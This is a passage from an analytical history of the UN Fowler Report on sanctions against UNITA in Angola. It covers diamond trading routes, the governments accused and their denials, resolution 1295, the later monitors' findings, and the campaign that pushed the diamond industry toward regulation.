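The Panel gave three reasons why UNITA could keep selling diamonds: it controlled diamond-mining areas, it could meet buyers safely abroad, and the stones were easy to sell in Antwerp. Angola's army was already reducing UNITA's territory. Sanctions could have the most effect on the meetings abroad and the sales in Antwerp.

In the mid-1990s, buyers often travelled to UNITA to get its diamonds. Ronnie De Decker, a South African arms dealer who called himself Watson, flew to Andulo in a Learjet with his brother Joe, a diamond trader who had once been one of De Beers's chosen customers. Ronnie negotiated the arms deal, and Joe then valued the parcel of diamonds with UNITA's experts. Sometimes Ronnie took the stones to Antwerp and came back with a lower offer, saying nobody there would pay more.

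Chartering a plane to Andulo was expensive, so when UNITA wanted cash rather than weapons, it and the diamond buyers often met in a third country. Only a friendly government could protect a courier carrying millions of dollars in diamonds. Before a delegation left for Burkina Faso, Savimbi would call President Blaise Compaoré. Bandua remembered Savimbi saying on one such call that everyone coming to buy or sell was his friend. Aristides Kangunga, who placed the calls, confirmed that Savimbi routinely spoke to Compaoré before these trips.

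Kigali, the capital of Rwanda, became another meeting place after 1998. The alliance was surprising because Rwanda had helped overthrow UNITA's patron, Mobutu. But in August 1998, two Rwandan battalions were trapped in western Congo. According to the Panel, Vice-President Paul Kagame contacted Savimbi, who let them retreat into northern Angola. Both men also wanted to remove Congo's new president, Laurent Kabila. Rwanda then reportedly let UNITA arrange diamond sales and meet arms brokers in Kigali, and introduced it to some of Rwanda's own brokers, including Bout.

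In Namibia the Panel found a smaller operation that apparently had no government protection. A UNITA general, Eduardo Wanani, got diamonds from diggers in the Cuango region and sold them from Windhoek.

The Panel also heard that De Beers's decision to stop buying Angolan diamonds had lowered the prices UNITA could get. It called the evidence for this substantial but anecdotal.

### The verdict on Antwerp

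According to the Panel, "extremely lax controls" in Antwerp made illegal trading easier and might even encourage it. Registration with the Diamond High Council was voluntary, so the 4,000 to 5,000 people in the city's grey market could legally work without registering, but they gave smugglers possible buyers for undeclared stones. Spot checks for UNITA's diamonds had produced no results. The government and the Diamond High Council had set up a diamond task force in 1999, but the Panel learned that it had never met.

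The Panel named two dealers, Johnny Seber and David Zollman, who it said were known in the industry to buy from UNITA, and noted that the industry had not blacklisted either of them. The Panel treated the evidence against Zollman inconsistently. It said in one passage that information about him had arrived shortly before its mandate ended and needed further investigation, but a few paragraphs later it called him a "longstanding and ongoing" UNITA contact without repeating that caution.

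The Panel thought that fear of losing business largely explained the weak rules. People in Antwerp often said that stricter regulation would send traders to other cities. The fear was reasonable because diamonds are easy to move, and a city that acted alone might lose its trade without reducing smuggling. But every other centre could have said the same, so the risk was a better argument for common rules than for weak ones. The Panel therefore wanted periodic checks in India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States as well as new measures in Antwerp.

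Belgium's ambassador, André Adam, disputed much of this in the afternoon session of 15 March, according to the UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting (Resumption 1)* (2000). He said the task force had been established in January 2000 and had already met five times. This means the Panel's account was out of date by the time the public read it, though it doesn't contradict the claim that the 1999 body had never met. Adam also said Belgium had kept the Sanctions Committee's chairman informed in February. Möllander told journalists that the new measures would have gone into the report if they had come a few weeks earlier.

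Adam called the figure of 4,000 to 5,000 dealers entirely wrong, because every importer and exporter had to enrol with the economics ministry's licensing office. However, someone who bought stones only within Antwerp was neither, so a smuggler could sell to such a buyer without either of them having to enrol. This was the gap the Panel had described. Adam argued more convincingly that Belgium was the only European Union country with a compulsory licensing system for diamond trade with countries outside the Union, which made Antwerp stricter than London in that respect.

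The Panel was easier on other diamond centres. It noted that two thirds of Britain's rough diamond imports had passed through Switzerland, but it made no similar judgement of London. Its findings do not mention Israel. Möllander said that members had inspected the controls there and received no evidence of violations. Israeli officials had told them that the controls were watertight and that very few rough diamonds arrived, which is an odd claim given that Israel is one of the world's main diamond centres.

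### The governments the Panel accused

The evidence varied a good deal from one government to another. The last column of this table assesses only the evidence the Panel published, and the Panel may have had more in its files.

| State and leader | Alleged acts | Strength of the published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zaire: Mobutu | Supplied end-user certificates and storage for weapons in return for diamonds and cash | Strong. More than one source gave first-hand testimony, and Bandua had seen the weapons in a warehouse. |
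| Togo: Eyadéma | Supplied certificates after May 1997, accepted diamonds and held UNITA's cash | Strong. Bandua and Kallias each said they had handed him diamonds, and Bulgaria confirmed 19 permits for arms exports to Togo. |
| Burkina Faso: Compaoré | Protected diamond sales, helped to send fuel and accepted money | Strong on diamond sales, with two named witnesses. Weaker on payments, with one. The Panel thought it "highly likely" that arms were diverted to UNITA. |
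| Rwanda: authorities "at the highest levels" | Protected diamond sales and meetings with arms brokers | Moderate. Several sources, but no named eyewitness. |
| Congo-Brazzaville: Lissouba | Helped UNITA to get fuel; his government also helped it to buy uniforms | Mixed. The fuel contact was his prime minister, and the report describes no act of his own. |
| Côte d'Ivoire: Bédié | Held money for UNITA; his government issued passports to its officials | Moderate on the money, with no named witness. The Panel confirmed the passports. |
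| Bulgaria: no leader named | Source of most of the arms UNITA bought from 1997 | Strong that arms flights came from Bulgaria. No evidence of contact between its government and UNITA. |
| Belgium: no leader named | Failed to police the Antwerp market | Strong on weak controls, though Belgium disputed the details. No accusation that the government helped UNITA. |

Mobutu and Pascal Lissouba had both lost power in 1997, before the Council banned UNITA's diamonds, so the cases against them concern the embargo on arms and fuel. Bédié had also lost power by the time the report appeared. Eyadéma and Compaoré were still in office, which made naming them far more sensitive.

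The Panel treated South Africa differently, concluding that the diamond deals there took place without the government's support. UNITA bought supplies in the country, and Karriça visited regularly. Flights left Lanseria airport, near Johannesburg, with Zambia or Congo as their stated destination, then turned towards UNITA's territory. South Africa was large and had many airfields, and UNITA officials could fly in without passing through immigration. The government acknowledged that UNITA's vice-president, António Dembo, had visited in 1999, though not as its guest. The government had found no evidence for a report that he had bought an anti-aircraft battery.

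The Panel likewise believed that Namibia's government did not know what UNITA was doing on its territory, but was dissatisfied that the government had failed to answer questions about a list of suspected UNITA officials. Namibia's delegate later apologised for the delay and told the Council that none of those people lived in the country.

Zambia is the hardest case to classify because the Panel accused its government of sheltering UNITA but not of supplying it. Zambian citizens had helped to smuggle fuel, but the Panel could not say whether officials had supported them. On travel, the Panel listed Zambia, Burkina Faso, Togo, Côte d'Ivoire and Rwanda as countries that had actively protected UNITA's representatives. It also named the head of Zambia's intelligence service as a regular contact of one senior UNITA official.

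A further group of countries, including the United States, France, Belgium, Portugal, Switzerland and South Africa, had knowingly let UNITA keep unofficial offices, though they gave no direct support. In France, the former UNITA office had become a study centre and then a cultural association, reportedly with the same staff in the same rooms.

### The denials of 15 March 2000

The countries named in the report could reply when the Council met on 15 March. Leaks had appeared in the press for several days, and Burkina Faso's ambassador, Michel Kafando, said he had seen the text only the evening before. He argued that the accused should have been able to answer before publication and have their answers printed with the charges. France made a similar complaint. Fowler replied that the Panel had visited these governments and that he had warned them in general terms about what was coming, but acknowledged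 that he had not given them details.

This was a weakness in the procedure. Sending out drafts would have increased the risk of leaks and political pressure, but the report leaked anyway. A chance to comment on specific passages would at least have settled when Belgium's task force met.

Kafando also objected that the evidence came from defectors who now had every reason to hurt Savimbi. Togo's ambassador, Roland Kpotsra, pointed out that the defectors had joined the government's army and suggested that they were repeating what others had whispered to them. He said that Sakaita had been kidnapped from Togo at 19 and had not defected, and that an Angolan diplomat had later been caught trying to take Sakaita's younger brother.

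The Panel partly addressed this objection by keeping Angolan officials out of the room and asking for witnesses at short notice, which made it harder for anyone to rehearse a story. But the officers still had to live in Angola and serve in its army afterwards, so their assurance that they were speaking freely proves little. They could also corroborate each other only to a limited extent, because they had worked for the same organisation and changed sides at about the same time, and two of them were brothers.

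The best support for the defectors came from evidence that neither they nor the Angolan government controlled. Bandua said that UNITA soldiers had trained in Bulgaria while posing as Zairians, and Bulgaria acknowledged training 40 "Zairian" specialists in anti-aircraft missiles at an academy in Shumen in 1996. The officers also said that arms had come from Eastern Europe on Togo's certificates, and Bulgaria had issued permits for arms exports to Togo. These records closely match the testimony, though they do not prove that the trainees or the weapons were UNITA's. At the Security Council's morning session, the American delegate said that his government's own information largely corroborated the report, according to the UN Security Council's *4113th Meeting* (2000). The report attributes no finding to Sakaita, so all the charges would stand even if Togo was right about the kidnapping.

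Kafando also raised more specific objections. He said that only Bandua had testified against Compaoré, although the Panel claimed to require three sources. The Panel wrote that many people had described payments to Compaoré, but it identified only Bandua, so readers could not check whether it had followed its own rule. The investigators also never saw the airport at Bobo-Dioulasso, which they had asked to inspect. Kafando said that nobody could authorise the request because the Panel had arrived in Burkina Faso while the relevant ministers were preparing for a regional summit in Togo. The Panel wrote that foreign ministry officials refused at once and the minister refused again several days later.

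Togo and France both complained about missing dates, which mattered because the sanctions had come in stages. Kallias's gift of diamonds to Eyadéma, for instance, dates from 1993, nearly five years before the diamond ban, so it was evidence of a corrupt relationship but not a breach of that ban. The arms embargo, however, was in force throughout the period when Eyadéma was supplying end-user certificates. Fowler assured France that the Panel had kept track of when each measure began, but the report often leaves readers to work this out.

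Kafando accused the Panel of concentrating on three French-speaking African countries and ignoring the people at the top of the trade. The Panel had severely criticised Bulgaria and Belgium and had listed several Western states that tolerated UNITA's offices, but every national leader it named was African. One likely reason is that its rules required direct evidence, and its best witnesses were UNITA officers who had met African presidents in person but had dealt with Eastern European suppliers only through brokers. The standard of proof protected people from careless accusations, but it also favoured those who worked through middlemen. Fowler admitted that "important missing links" remained between the certificates and the decisions to release the weapons.

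Rwanda's ambassador, Joseph Mutaboba, denied that anyone in his country had been in contact with Savimbi. He confirmed that Rwandan troops had left through Angola, in what he called a successful rescue operation. Two battalions seem unlikely to have crossed UNITA's territory without some arrangement, but an arrangement over troops would not prove the diamond sales.

Bulgaria's ambassador, Vladimir Sotirov, also rejected the charges. He pointed out that his government had answered the Panel's questions in writing, and that the Panel had used its answers against it. Russia had sent no substantive reply by the time the report was finished, and the report treated it less harshly. Any future panel would need to consider that governments will learn not to reply if replying leads to accusations and silence does not. The Panel's only defence against this was to publish the names of those that had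 not replied, which it did.

Uganda's long denial mostly answered questions that the Panel had asked in Kampala. The report itself says little about Uganda except that some aircraft had refuelled at Entebbe on the way to Andulo.

### The recommendations

The Panel made 39 recommendations. The most controversial would have punished governments that deliberately broke the sanctions, for example with a three-year arms embargo or a ban on hosting UN conferences. The Panel also recommended that states license arms brokers and verify end-user certificates. It wanted an arrest warrant for Karriça and a reward for anyone who traced UNITA's assets. Its last recommendation was continued monitoring, and the UN Security Council set up a small body to do this in April 2000.

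Six recommendations dealt with diamonds:

- Number 13: states should confiscate rough diamonds if the holder cannot show that their origin is legal.
- Number 14: states should punish people and companies that deliberately trade in UNITA's diamonds, and the industry should blacklist them worldwide.
- Number 15: Belgium's government and diamond industry should work with the Sanctions Committee to keep UNITA out of the market, with checks in other centres so that traders do not simply move.
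- Number 16: countries with important diamond markets should make it a crime to deal in undeclared rough diamonds.
- Number 17: a conference of experts should design a system of controls covering diamonds from the mine to the bourses, the exchanges where dealers trade them.
- Number 18: the diamond industry should make sure that its members everywhere obey the sanctions against UNITA.

Numbers 14, 15 and 18 were meant to make the existing ban work. Number 13 went further by putting the burden of proof on the holder of any rough diamond, as resolution 1173 had done for importers of Angolan diamonds. That requirement could not work well while only Angolan diamonds needed certificates of origin.

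Recommendation 17 could fill this gap because its controls would apply to every country's diamonds throughout the trade. The Panel did not specify the system's design, but it asked for a database of diamond characteristics and for ways to detect stones that had entered a trading centre without a customs declaration. It also shared southern African producers' worry that solving Angola's problem might damage an industry on which their economies depended. Adam rejected much of what the Panel had written about Antwerp, but he welcomed this recommendation for a common system, which would also bind Antwerp's competitors, and promised that Belgium would take part in the conference.

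## What the Security Council did with the report and how far the sanctions weakened UNITA

In April 2000 the Security Council had to decide whether to punish the governments that the Panel had accused, as the Panel proposed, or to warn them and keep investigating. The Panel's proposals included an arms embargo followed by three years of "international probation". It also suggested that other states require visas from an offending country's citizens and refuse to back those citizens for senior UN posts.

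UNITA's helpers had broken the arms embargo for more than six years without penalty, so another warning might not have deterred them. But Togo, Burkina Faso, Rwanda and Bulgaria had all denied the charges in March, and the Panel had not published enough evidence to settle whether they were true. One speaker in the UN Security Council's afternoon session of 18 April supported the planned resolution but asked for "irrefutable evidence".

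Votes probably mattered as well, because sanctions against a state need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. France and Russia both had vetoes. The Panel had criticised France for tolerating an unofficial UNITA office, and Russia had not properly answered the Panel's questions. Ukraine and Namibia, which also appeared in the report, held seats that year. A threat was easier to agree on than an embargo, and all fifteen members voted for the threat on 18 April, according to the UN (2000) voting record.

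### Resolution 1295

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1295 (2000)* declared the Council ready to consider "appropriate action" against states that it found to have broken the sanctions, and set 18 November 2000 as the deadline for a first decision. A speaker quoted in the Council's *4129th meeting* (2000) called this a "seven-month process" in which the named states would have time to send information and show compliance. A government that dropped UNITA by November could therefore hope to escape punishment, which gave it a better reason to change than an immediate penalty for past conduct would have.

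The rest of the resolution was worded as requests. In 1997 and 1998 the Council had used the word "decides" for orders that states had to obey. In resolution 1295 it used that word only in the closing formula that keeps a subject on its agenda. Elsewhere it used "encourages", "invites", "urges" and "calls upon". The table compares the main recommendations with the resolution's text. Even the recommendations marked "adopted" became requests.

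| What the Panel recommended | What the Council did in resolution 1295 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on governments that deliberately broke the measures (1, 22, 37) | Promised to consider action, with a first decision due by 18 November | Softened |
| Continued monitoring (39) | Asked for up to five experts for six months | Adopted |
| A conference on diamond controls from the mine to the bourses (17) | Welcomed the idea and South Africa's plan to host a conference | Adopted |
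| Confiscation of rough diamonds whose holder cannot show a legal origin (13) | Encouraged "significant penalties" for possessing stones imported in breach of resolution 1173 | Softened |
| Licences and national databases for arms brokers (2) | Encouraged states to monitor and regulate arms exports, including by brokers | Softened |
| National laws making it a crime to break the sanctions (31) | Urged all states to pass and enforce them | Adopted |
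| A blacklist of people and companies (14, 36) | Nothing | Dropped |
| Compliance as a test for joining NATO or the European Union (5) | Nothing | Dropped |
| An arrest warrant for UNITA's agent Karriça (24) | Nothing | Dropped |

The change to recommendation 13 mattered most for the diamond trade. The Panel had put the burden of proof on the dealer, but under the Council's version the authorities first had to show that someone had imported the stone illegally from Angola, which was very hard once the stone was on the market. The lack of a blacklist also helped dealers. The Panel had published some of their names, but no bourse or customs office had to act on them.

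### The five monitors

The Secretary-General was supposed to appoint the experts within 30 days. He established the Monitoring Mechanism on 11 July, nearly eight weeks late, according to the Security Council's record of a debate in February 2001. Juan Larraín, a Chilean ambassador, chaired it. The other members were Lena Sundh of Sweden, Christine Gordon of the United Kingdom, James Manzou of Zimbabwe and Ismaila Seck of Senegal. Their job was to follow up the Panel's leads, investigate new violations and propose ways to enforce the sanctions better. They delivered an interim report in October and a much longer one on 21 December.

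The UN Security Council's monitors made one important change to the Panel's procedure by deciding to put allegations to the people and governments concerned before publishing them. Burkina Faso and France had complained that those the Panel accused never got to answer specific charges before publication. Some information still reached the monitors too late for them to seek a response.

The monitors corrected the Panel's identification of "Watson", the arms dealer who supplied UNITA in 1993 and 1994. The Panel had named him as Ronnie De Decker, after the defector General Bandua identified Watson as one of the De Decker brothers. When the monitors showed Bandua photographs of several men, he immediately picked out Fred Rindel, a former South African officer, as Watson and did not recognise Ronnie De Decker. Rindel admitted doing business with UNITA but denied dealing in arms. The Panel's account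 of the brothers' diamond dealing still stood, but it had publicly accused the wrong man of being Watson, despite its rule that every finding needed more than one source.

### Forged papers from Togo, genuine ones from Burkina Faso

The monitors also overturned part of the case against Togo. The Panel believed that UNITA's brokers had bought arms with end-user certificates supplied by President Eyadéma. Bulgaria gave the monitors 18 certificates in Togo's name, and Bulgarian companies had fully or partly filled the orders under nine of them. The weapons, exported in 1997 and 1998, included 20,000 mortar bombs, 6,300 anti-tank rockets and 100 anti-aircraft missiles, and the whole order cost about 14 million dollars. Forensic examiners compared the signatures and seals with originals from Togo and concluded that all 18 certificates were forged.

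Togo admitted giving UNITA just one certificate, which its army chief had signed and handed to Karriça in July 1997. The monitors believed that the forgers had used it as a model. They still held Togo responsible, arguing that UNITA could not have operated there without official consent. This is plausible, since three flights had brought UNITA's weapons to Togo that summer. More than two years later, Togolese officials said they could not tell which country had exported the weapons because the papers were in Cyrillic. But the Bulgarian export permits were much weaker evidence of Eyadéma's role than they had seemed, because forgers needed only one genuine certificate to copy.

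The monitors accepted that Bulgarian officials had believed the certificates, which seems generous. Of the 38 flights that carried the weapons, most were declared as bound for a town in the Democratic Republic of Congo or Tanzania, and only one passed through Togo's capital. Anyone comparing the certificates with the flight records would have had good reason to ask why weapons supposedly meant for Togo were going to the other side of Africa.

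Romania had exported arms in March 1999 on certificates bearing the name of Colonel Gilbert Diendéré, a senior officer in the military staff of Burkina Faso's president. Diendéré denied signing them and his government called them forgeries, but the same examiners found them authentic. The monitors concluded that someone had diverted the weapons, though they could not establish where.

They received contradictory explanations about Rwanda but believed that its army had cooperated with UNITA at least once, and that some Ugandan soldiers had taken part. This supports the Panel's account of the retreat through Angola, but not its charge that Rwanda protected UNITA's diamond sales.

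### UNITA's diamond sales in 2000

Diamond sales left far fewer records than weapons purchases. According to the monitors, UNITA now sold diamonds in three main ways. Small traders bought stones for larger diamond cutters and sent them through tax havens, which hid where the stones came from. UNITA's agents also invited buyers to bid for parcels of stones at sales outside Angola. The third route was through South Africa's small diamond exchanges, where sellers needed a licence, so UNITA probably used intermediaries.

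Much of this trade never reached the open market and would not show up in trade statistics. The common estimate that UNITA had produced $150 million worth of diamonds in 1999 assumed that a larger supply would have been visible, so the monitors distrusted it. They thought the true figure was almost certainly higher but did not give one. They expected lower production in 2000 because UNITA had lost more mines, though Savimbi could still sell from his stockpile.

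The monitors found that the controls had improved. Antwerp now kept a watchlist of 15 African countries whose exports might include rebel diamonds. Swiss customs officers examined parcels entering and leaving the airport free zones. In January 2000 Angola had given the company ASCorp the exclusive right to buy its diamonds, and it was introducing buyers' licences that expired after three months. The monitors suggested ASCorp as a possible model for other countries, although they had not had time to visit its buying offices.

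Credible sources also told the monitors that major dealers, including well-known clients of De Beers, were knowingly buying UNITA's diamonds. Some of these dealers had reportedly run buying offices near the Congolese border since early 2000 and accepted Angolan stones without certificates. The monitors wanted more proof and published no names. They concluded that neither certificates of origin nor "naming and shaming" would stop dealers who had long dealt with UNITA and wanted its better stones.

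### The punishment that never came

The deadline of 18 November passed without sanctions on any of the named states. A month later, the monitors were still recommending that the Council consider such sanctions. Fowler, the Sanctions Committee's most active chairman, had left in August, and Canada's term on the Council ended ten days after the monitors reported. Gold (2006), in *The attempt to regulate conflict diamonds*, argues that momentum faded because other members were less willing to lead.

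The Council never imposed sanctions on a state or a national leader for helping UNITA. Uppsala University's *Terminated sanctions*, a list of past UN measures, includes Rwanda and Côte d'Ivoire but not Togo. The Council sanctioned those two countries for other reasons. Its arms embargo on Rwanda dates from 1994, four years before Rwanda's reported alliance with UNITA, and its measures on Côte d'Ivoire began in 2004, years after Bédié lost power.

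Eyadéma escaped even the diplomatic embarrassment the Panel had proposed. The Panel had recommended against holding international conferences in offending countries, which Human Rights Watch (2000) noted was aimed at Togo, soon to chair the Organization of African Unity (OAU). The OAU held its July 2000 summit in Togo anyway, and Eyadéma became its chairman. In 2001 the OAU's *Decision on the Situation in Angola* praised the UN monitors and urged every member to comply strictly with the sanctions.

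### Did the sanctions defeat UNITA?

The Council said in resolution 1295 that the sanctions were meant to make UNITA carry out the peace agreements and to limit its ability to fight. They did not achieve the first aim. Savimbi kept fighting until government troops killed him on 22 February 2002. UNITA's remaining leaders signed a ceasefire six weeks later, on 4 April. The Council suspended the travel ban in May so that these leaders could take part in the peace process, and ended all the sanctions on 9 December 2002.

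The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international research project, reached the same verdict. It divided UN sanctions between 1991 and 2013 into episodes, periods in which the measures stayed broadly the same, and rated all four episodes against UNITA as ineffective at forcing the group to change its behaviour. Of 40 episodes aimed at armed groups, it judged that 4 had forced the group to change and 26 had not, and did not rate the other 10. Sanctions meant to restrict what a group could do did somewhat better, with 9 successes and 25 failures.

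It is harder to tell whether the sanctions limited UNITA's ability to fight. The best evidence that they did comes from early 1999, when UNITA still held Andulo. That February, UNITA ran so short of cash that Eyadéma paid the expenses of Savimbi's family in Togo. The UN Security Council's Panel thought UNITA had probably had trouble arranging good diamond sales. But the shortage was temporary, and UNITA later repaid Eyadéma.

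Other signs of pressure have more than one explanation. UNITA was desperately short of fuel in January 1999, but the fuel embargo was by then more than five years old. UNITA had lost its supplies from Zaire and Congo-Brazzaville when friendly governments fell in 1997, and the return of fighting had largely cut off its supplies inside Angola. The defections of senior officers fit a military explanation even better than the fuel shortage does, because the Panel's main witnesses changed sides only after the army had captured Andulo.

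Both groups of UN investigators reported that brokers and transporters charged UNITA more as the risk of exposure grew, but neither said how much more. UNITA could probably have absorbed a large increase at the height of its diamond income. The Bulgarian orders were priced at 14 million dollars, just over 2 percent of the 600 million dollars' worth of diamonds that UNITA mined in 1997. UNITA must have paid more than that once brokers and airlines had taken their share, and it bought other weapons too. Even so, higher prices could have hurt it badly only after its income had collapsed.

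UNITA weakened mainly because the army captured its diamond mines. The offensive that began in September 1999 took Andulo, Bailundo and important diamond areas around the Kwanza River, and destroyed most of UNITA's ability to fight a conventional war. This happened before the Fowler Report appeared in March 2000. The government could also pay for a long campaign with income from Angola's oil, which, as Gold points out, it controlled throughout. The UN measures added to this advantage because the government could still import weapons openly, while UNITA had to use brokers and false papers.

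The case that sanctions stopped UNITA from recovering is stronger. After a severe defeat in 1994, Savimbi used the peace that followed to build a larger army than before, but he did not manage to do so again after 1999. By the end of 2000, the monitors found that little fuel or ammunition was reaching UNITA and that supporters were often carrying it across the border on foot. Sanctions, publicity and the new diamond controls may all have contributed. But after 1999 UNITA also lacked three advantages it had after 1994, which were a ceasefire, control of the rich Cuango valley and Mobutu's help next door. The monitors said there was "no doubt" that sanctions, together with the army's operations, were hurting UNITA, but that it was difficult to say how much.

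Some later writers are more positive. Möllander subtitled his 2009 account "A Committee Success Revisited", though as the Panel's chairman he had a personal stake in that verdict. *From failure to success* (2009), Wolf-Christian Paes's chapter on Angola in a book about arms embargoes, also has a favourable title but stresses how directly politics elsewhere in southern Africa affected the war. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, a study of UNITA and the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel movement in Sierra Leone, suggests designing sanctions to constrain armed groups because their leaders are so hard to coerce. Angola's experience fits that advice, since the army defeated UNITA and the sanctions probably made the defeat harder to reverse.

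### What naming achieved

Governments responded to the publicity, but often with measures that involved little sacrifice. In May 2000 Togo ordered 56 Angolans to leave. Its officials later gave the monitors three different accounts, saying they had deported the Angolans to Ghana and Benin, left them at the border, or simply told them to go. Two people on the list did not exist, and several were children whom the sanctions did not cover. Some of the rest had apparently never left. Burkina Faso barred all Angolans who were not on official business, but UNITA's agents generally used other countries' passports, so the monitors thought the agents were probably still there.

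States that cared more about their reputation with Western governments made more useful changes. Belgium improved its checks on diamonds, and Bulgaria, which hoped to join NATO and the European Union, tightened its arms export laws. Côte d'Ivoire's new government decided to replace all the country's passports because so many foreigners had obtained them.

The Council's threat was still open for most of the year, so publicity alone can't be credited with these changes. Togo's expulsion order came a month after resolution 1295, and Burkina Faso banned imports of diamonds from conflict zones in October, a month before the deadline. The timing suggests that both governments had the November deadline in mind. If so, publicity worked partly because of a threat that the Council never carried out, and it might work less well on governments that had seen the deadline pass without consequences.

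Publicity had less effect on traders than on governments, partly because traders were easier to replace. When agents and businessmen became known, UNITA replaced them with unknown ones. In South Africa, for example, businessmen who cared only about profit took over from UNITA's old political friends. These changes must have taken UNITA time and money, but they did not end the trade.

The Council soon used expert panels for other wars. Its July 2000 resolution on Sierra Leone's diamonds created a panel of up to five experts to investigate violations. Another panel studied the plunder of natural resources in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The Angola monitors arranged regular consultations with these panels because the same arms dealers and airlines kept appearing in different wars.

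Gold found the later reports less detailed and less likely to name people. But his account of the UN's work stops in mid-2002, and that October the Congo panel published long lists of companies and individuals it accused of wrongdoing.

The Council did punish Liberia for helping a different rebel group. In December 2000 the Sierra Leone panel reported that President Charles Taylor of Liberia was supporting the Revolutionary United Front and profiting from its diamonds. In March 2001 the Council tightened its arms embargo on Liberia and gave Taylor two months to end this support. He failed to satisfy the Council, so in May it banned imports of Liberian diamonds and foreign travel by senior Liberian officials. The Angola Panel had wanted penalties of this kind for UNITA's helpers. Taylor had fewer powerful allies than some of the governments named in the Fowler Report. The rebels he backed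 also still held Sierra Leone's main diamond fields, while UNITA had already lost most of its own.

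## How campaigners moved the diamond industry to accept regulation

The Security Council never punished the dealers who bought UNITA's diamonds, and few dealers had much to fear from their own governments. Yet in July 2000 the diamond trade's two international associations asked governments to seal, certify and register every parcel of rough diamonds crossing a border, and to prosecute anyone who knowingly dealt in conflict diamonds. By then a handful of campaign groups had spent nineteen months persuading the trade that the issue of conflict diamonds could ruin its sales.

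### Why the trade was vulnerable

A diamond ring has little practical use, and most buyers pay for what it represents. De Beers spent heavily to maintain this appeal. Its 1997 annual report, which Global Witness cited, put its advertising of diamond jewellery at close to 200 million dollars a year, and the whole industry benefited. Andrew Bone, the company's public affairs manager, told Espelund that diamonds were "about love, about commitment". Photographs of people whose hands rebels had cut off threatened that association for every jeweller at once, because customers could not tell a polished stone from Sierra Leone from one mined in Botswana. Oil would be much harder to boycott, as a writer for an American jewellers' magazine pointed out in JCK's *‘Conflict’ Resolution?*

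The trade's concentration also helped the campaigners. Global Witness had only nine people in its London office, but it needed to press just one dominant company and one dominant market, Antwerp. Retail sales were concentrated too, with the United States accounting for about half of the 56 billion dollars spent each year on diamonds and diamond jewellery, according to the head of the trade association Jewelers of America (*Statement of Matthew A. Runci, Ph.D*, 2000). A campaign that put off American shoppers could therefore damage the whole industry.

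### The reports and the film

Global Witness published its first report on diamonds, *A Rough Trade*, in December 1998, five months into the UN ban. It wanted certificates of origin for all diamonds. It also wanted De Beers to explain publicly what it had changed to obey the ban, tell the UN about anyone who offered it Angolan stones, and stop supplying any regular customer who bought from UNITA. Global Witness said that dealers caught with UNITA's diamonds should lose them and pay heavy fines, which would help to rebuild Angola. It argued that diamond companies had escaped the public scrutiny that Shell and the mining company RTZ already faced.

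Alex Yearsley, a researcher at Global Witness, told Espelund that the group gave its first informal briefing at the Security Council in January 1999. He said De Beers at first "put its head in the sand". Bone called the report good but biased, and complained that it blamed the industry for everything, as if Savimbi had nothing to do with the war.

In late 1999 Global Witness joined the German aid group Medico International and two Dutch organisations, NIZA and NOVIB, in a campaign called Fatal Transactions. The campaign aimed to tell consumers that diamonds might have paid for a war, according to *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade* (Bieri, 2009), which is based partly on more than twenty interviews with campaigners, officials and people in the industry. The British Foreign Office paid for part of Global Witness's publicity. In November 1999 the American congressman Tony Hall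 introduced a bill that would have required sellers to tell customers which country a diamond came from.

The campaign had been mostly about Angola until the Canadian group Partnership Africa Canada extended it to Sierra Leone, where the Revolutionary United Front was notorious for cutting off civilians' limbs. Ian Smillie recalls in Asia Research News that a small group in Ottawa was discussing the war when a Sierra Leonean-Canadian member, Adrian Labor, said it was really about diamonds and would not end until somebody did something about them. In January 2000, *The Heart of The Matter* (Smillie, Gberie and Hazleton 2000) argued that no peace in Sierra Leone would last unless governments and companies reformed how diamonds were mined and sold. According to Partnership Africa Canada's *Diamonds and Human Security* (2000), the report was meant above all to influence that war, because the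 rebels were smuggling diamonds into Liberia in exchange for arms.

On 3 February 2000 CNN broadcast *Cry Freetown*, a documentary about the victims of the war in Sierra Leone. The World Diamond Council, in its own history, describes the film as a turning point that set off a flood of news stories, many with photographs of mutilated children. The two campaign reports had traced smuggling routes and compared trade statistics, subjects few jewellery buyers would ever read about. Television showed a much larger audience what the rebels did, and campaigners had already linked that violence to diamonds.

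### A consumer campaign without a boycott

Accounts of the period differ on whether there was a consumer campaign. JCK reported that Global Witness began one in October 1999, though a later JCK article gives the date as November. But just before the Antwerp congress in July 2000, about 60 American organisations were still threatening to start a "consumer awareness" campaign. After the congress, Amnesty International USA and the Christian aid group World Vision announced another, with leaflets and demonstrations at large retailers such as Tiffany.

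These accounts describe different activities. From late 1999, campaigners in Europe told the public where some diamonds came from and what their sale funded. According to Bieri, Fatal Transactions presented this as the buyer's right to know and did not ask anyone to stop buying. The American groups planned to protest at shops only after the industry had accepted regulation in principle, and they too said they were not calling for a boycott.

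Campaigners did not call for a boycott mainly because it would have harmed peaceful African producers. According to Runci, diamonds provided 75 percent of Botswana's foreign exchange earnings, 65 percent of its government revenue and a third of its economy. They brought in 40 percent of Namibia's foreign exchange, and the industry employed 30,000 people in South Africa. Runci spoke for the industry and had an interest in stressing these figures, but campaigners accepted the point. Shoppers could not boycott only UNITA's diamonds because nobody could identify them in a shop. Refusing all diamonds would have hurt Botswana far more than Savimbi, who had a stockpile and could sell to dealers who did not ask where the diamonds came from.

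The three southern African governments were also more useful as allies. They worried that customers would turn against all African diamonds, so they had their own reason to want a system that separated their stones from the rebels'. A boycott would probably have made them defend the industry against the campaigners.

Bieri notes that it was hard to publish pictures of amputees without encouraging people to stop buying diamonds. This made the campaign more threatening, because shocked customers might stop buying even if De Beers persuaded Global Witness not to call a boycott. People in the industry told Bieri that they had feared a repeat of the campaign against fur. Fowler made the same comparison in his speech to the Antwerp congress, according to the Maclean's article *Stopping the Brutal Diamond Trade* (2000), warning delegates that a few "very shrill and very effective" activists had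 destroyed Canada's 400-year-old fur industry.

### De Beers leaves Angola

De Beers's purchases on the open market reached a record in 1996, largely because of Angola. In October 1999 the company almost entirely stopped buying Angolan diamonds.

Bone told Espelund that by then De Beers had "indisputable evidence" that Angola's certificates of origin were not wholly reliable. This does not explain the timing, because Global Witness had described the certificates' defects ten months earlier and Angola was about to introduce a better certificate. In those ten months, however, Fowler had given De Beers his warning about public exposure and the Panel of Experts had started work, so the risk of being caught had grown.

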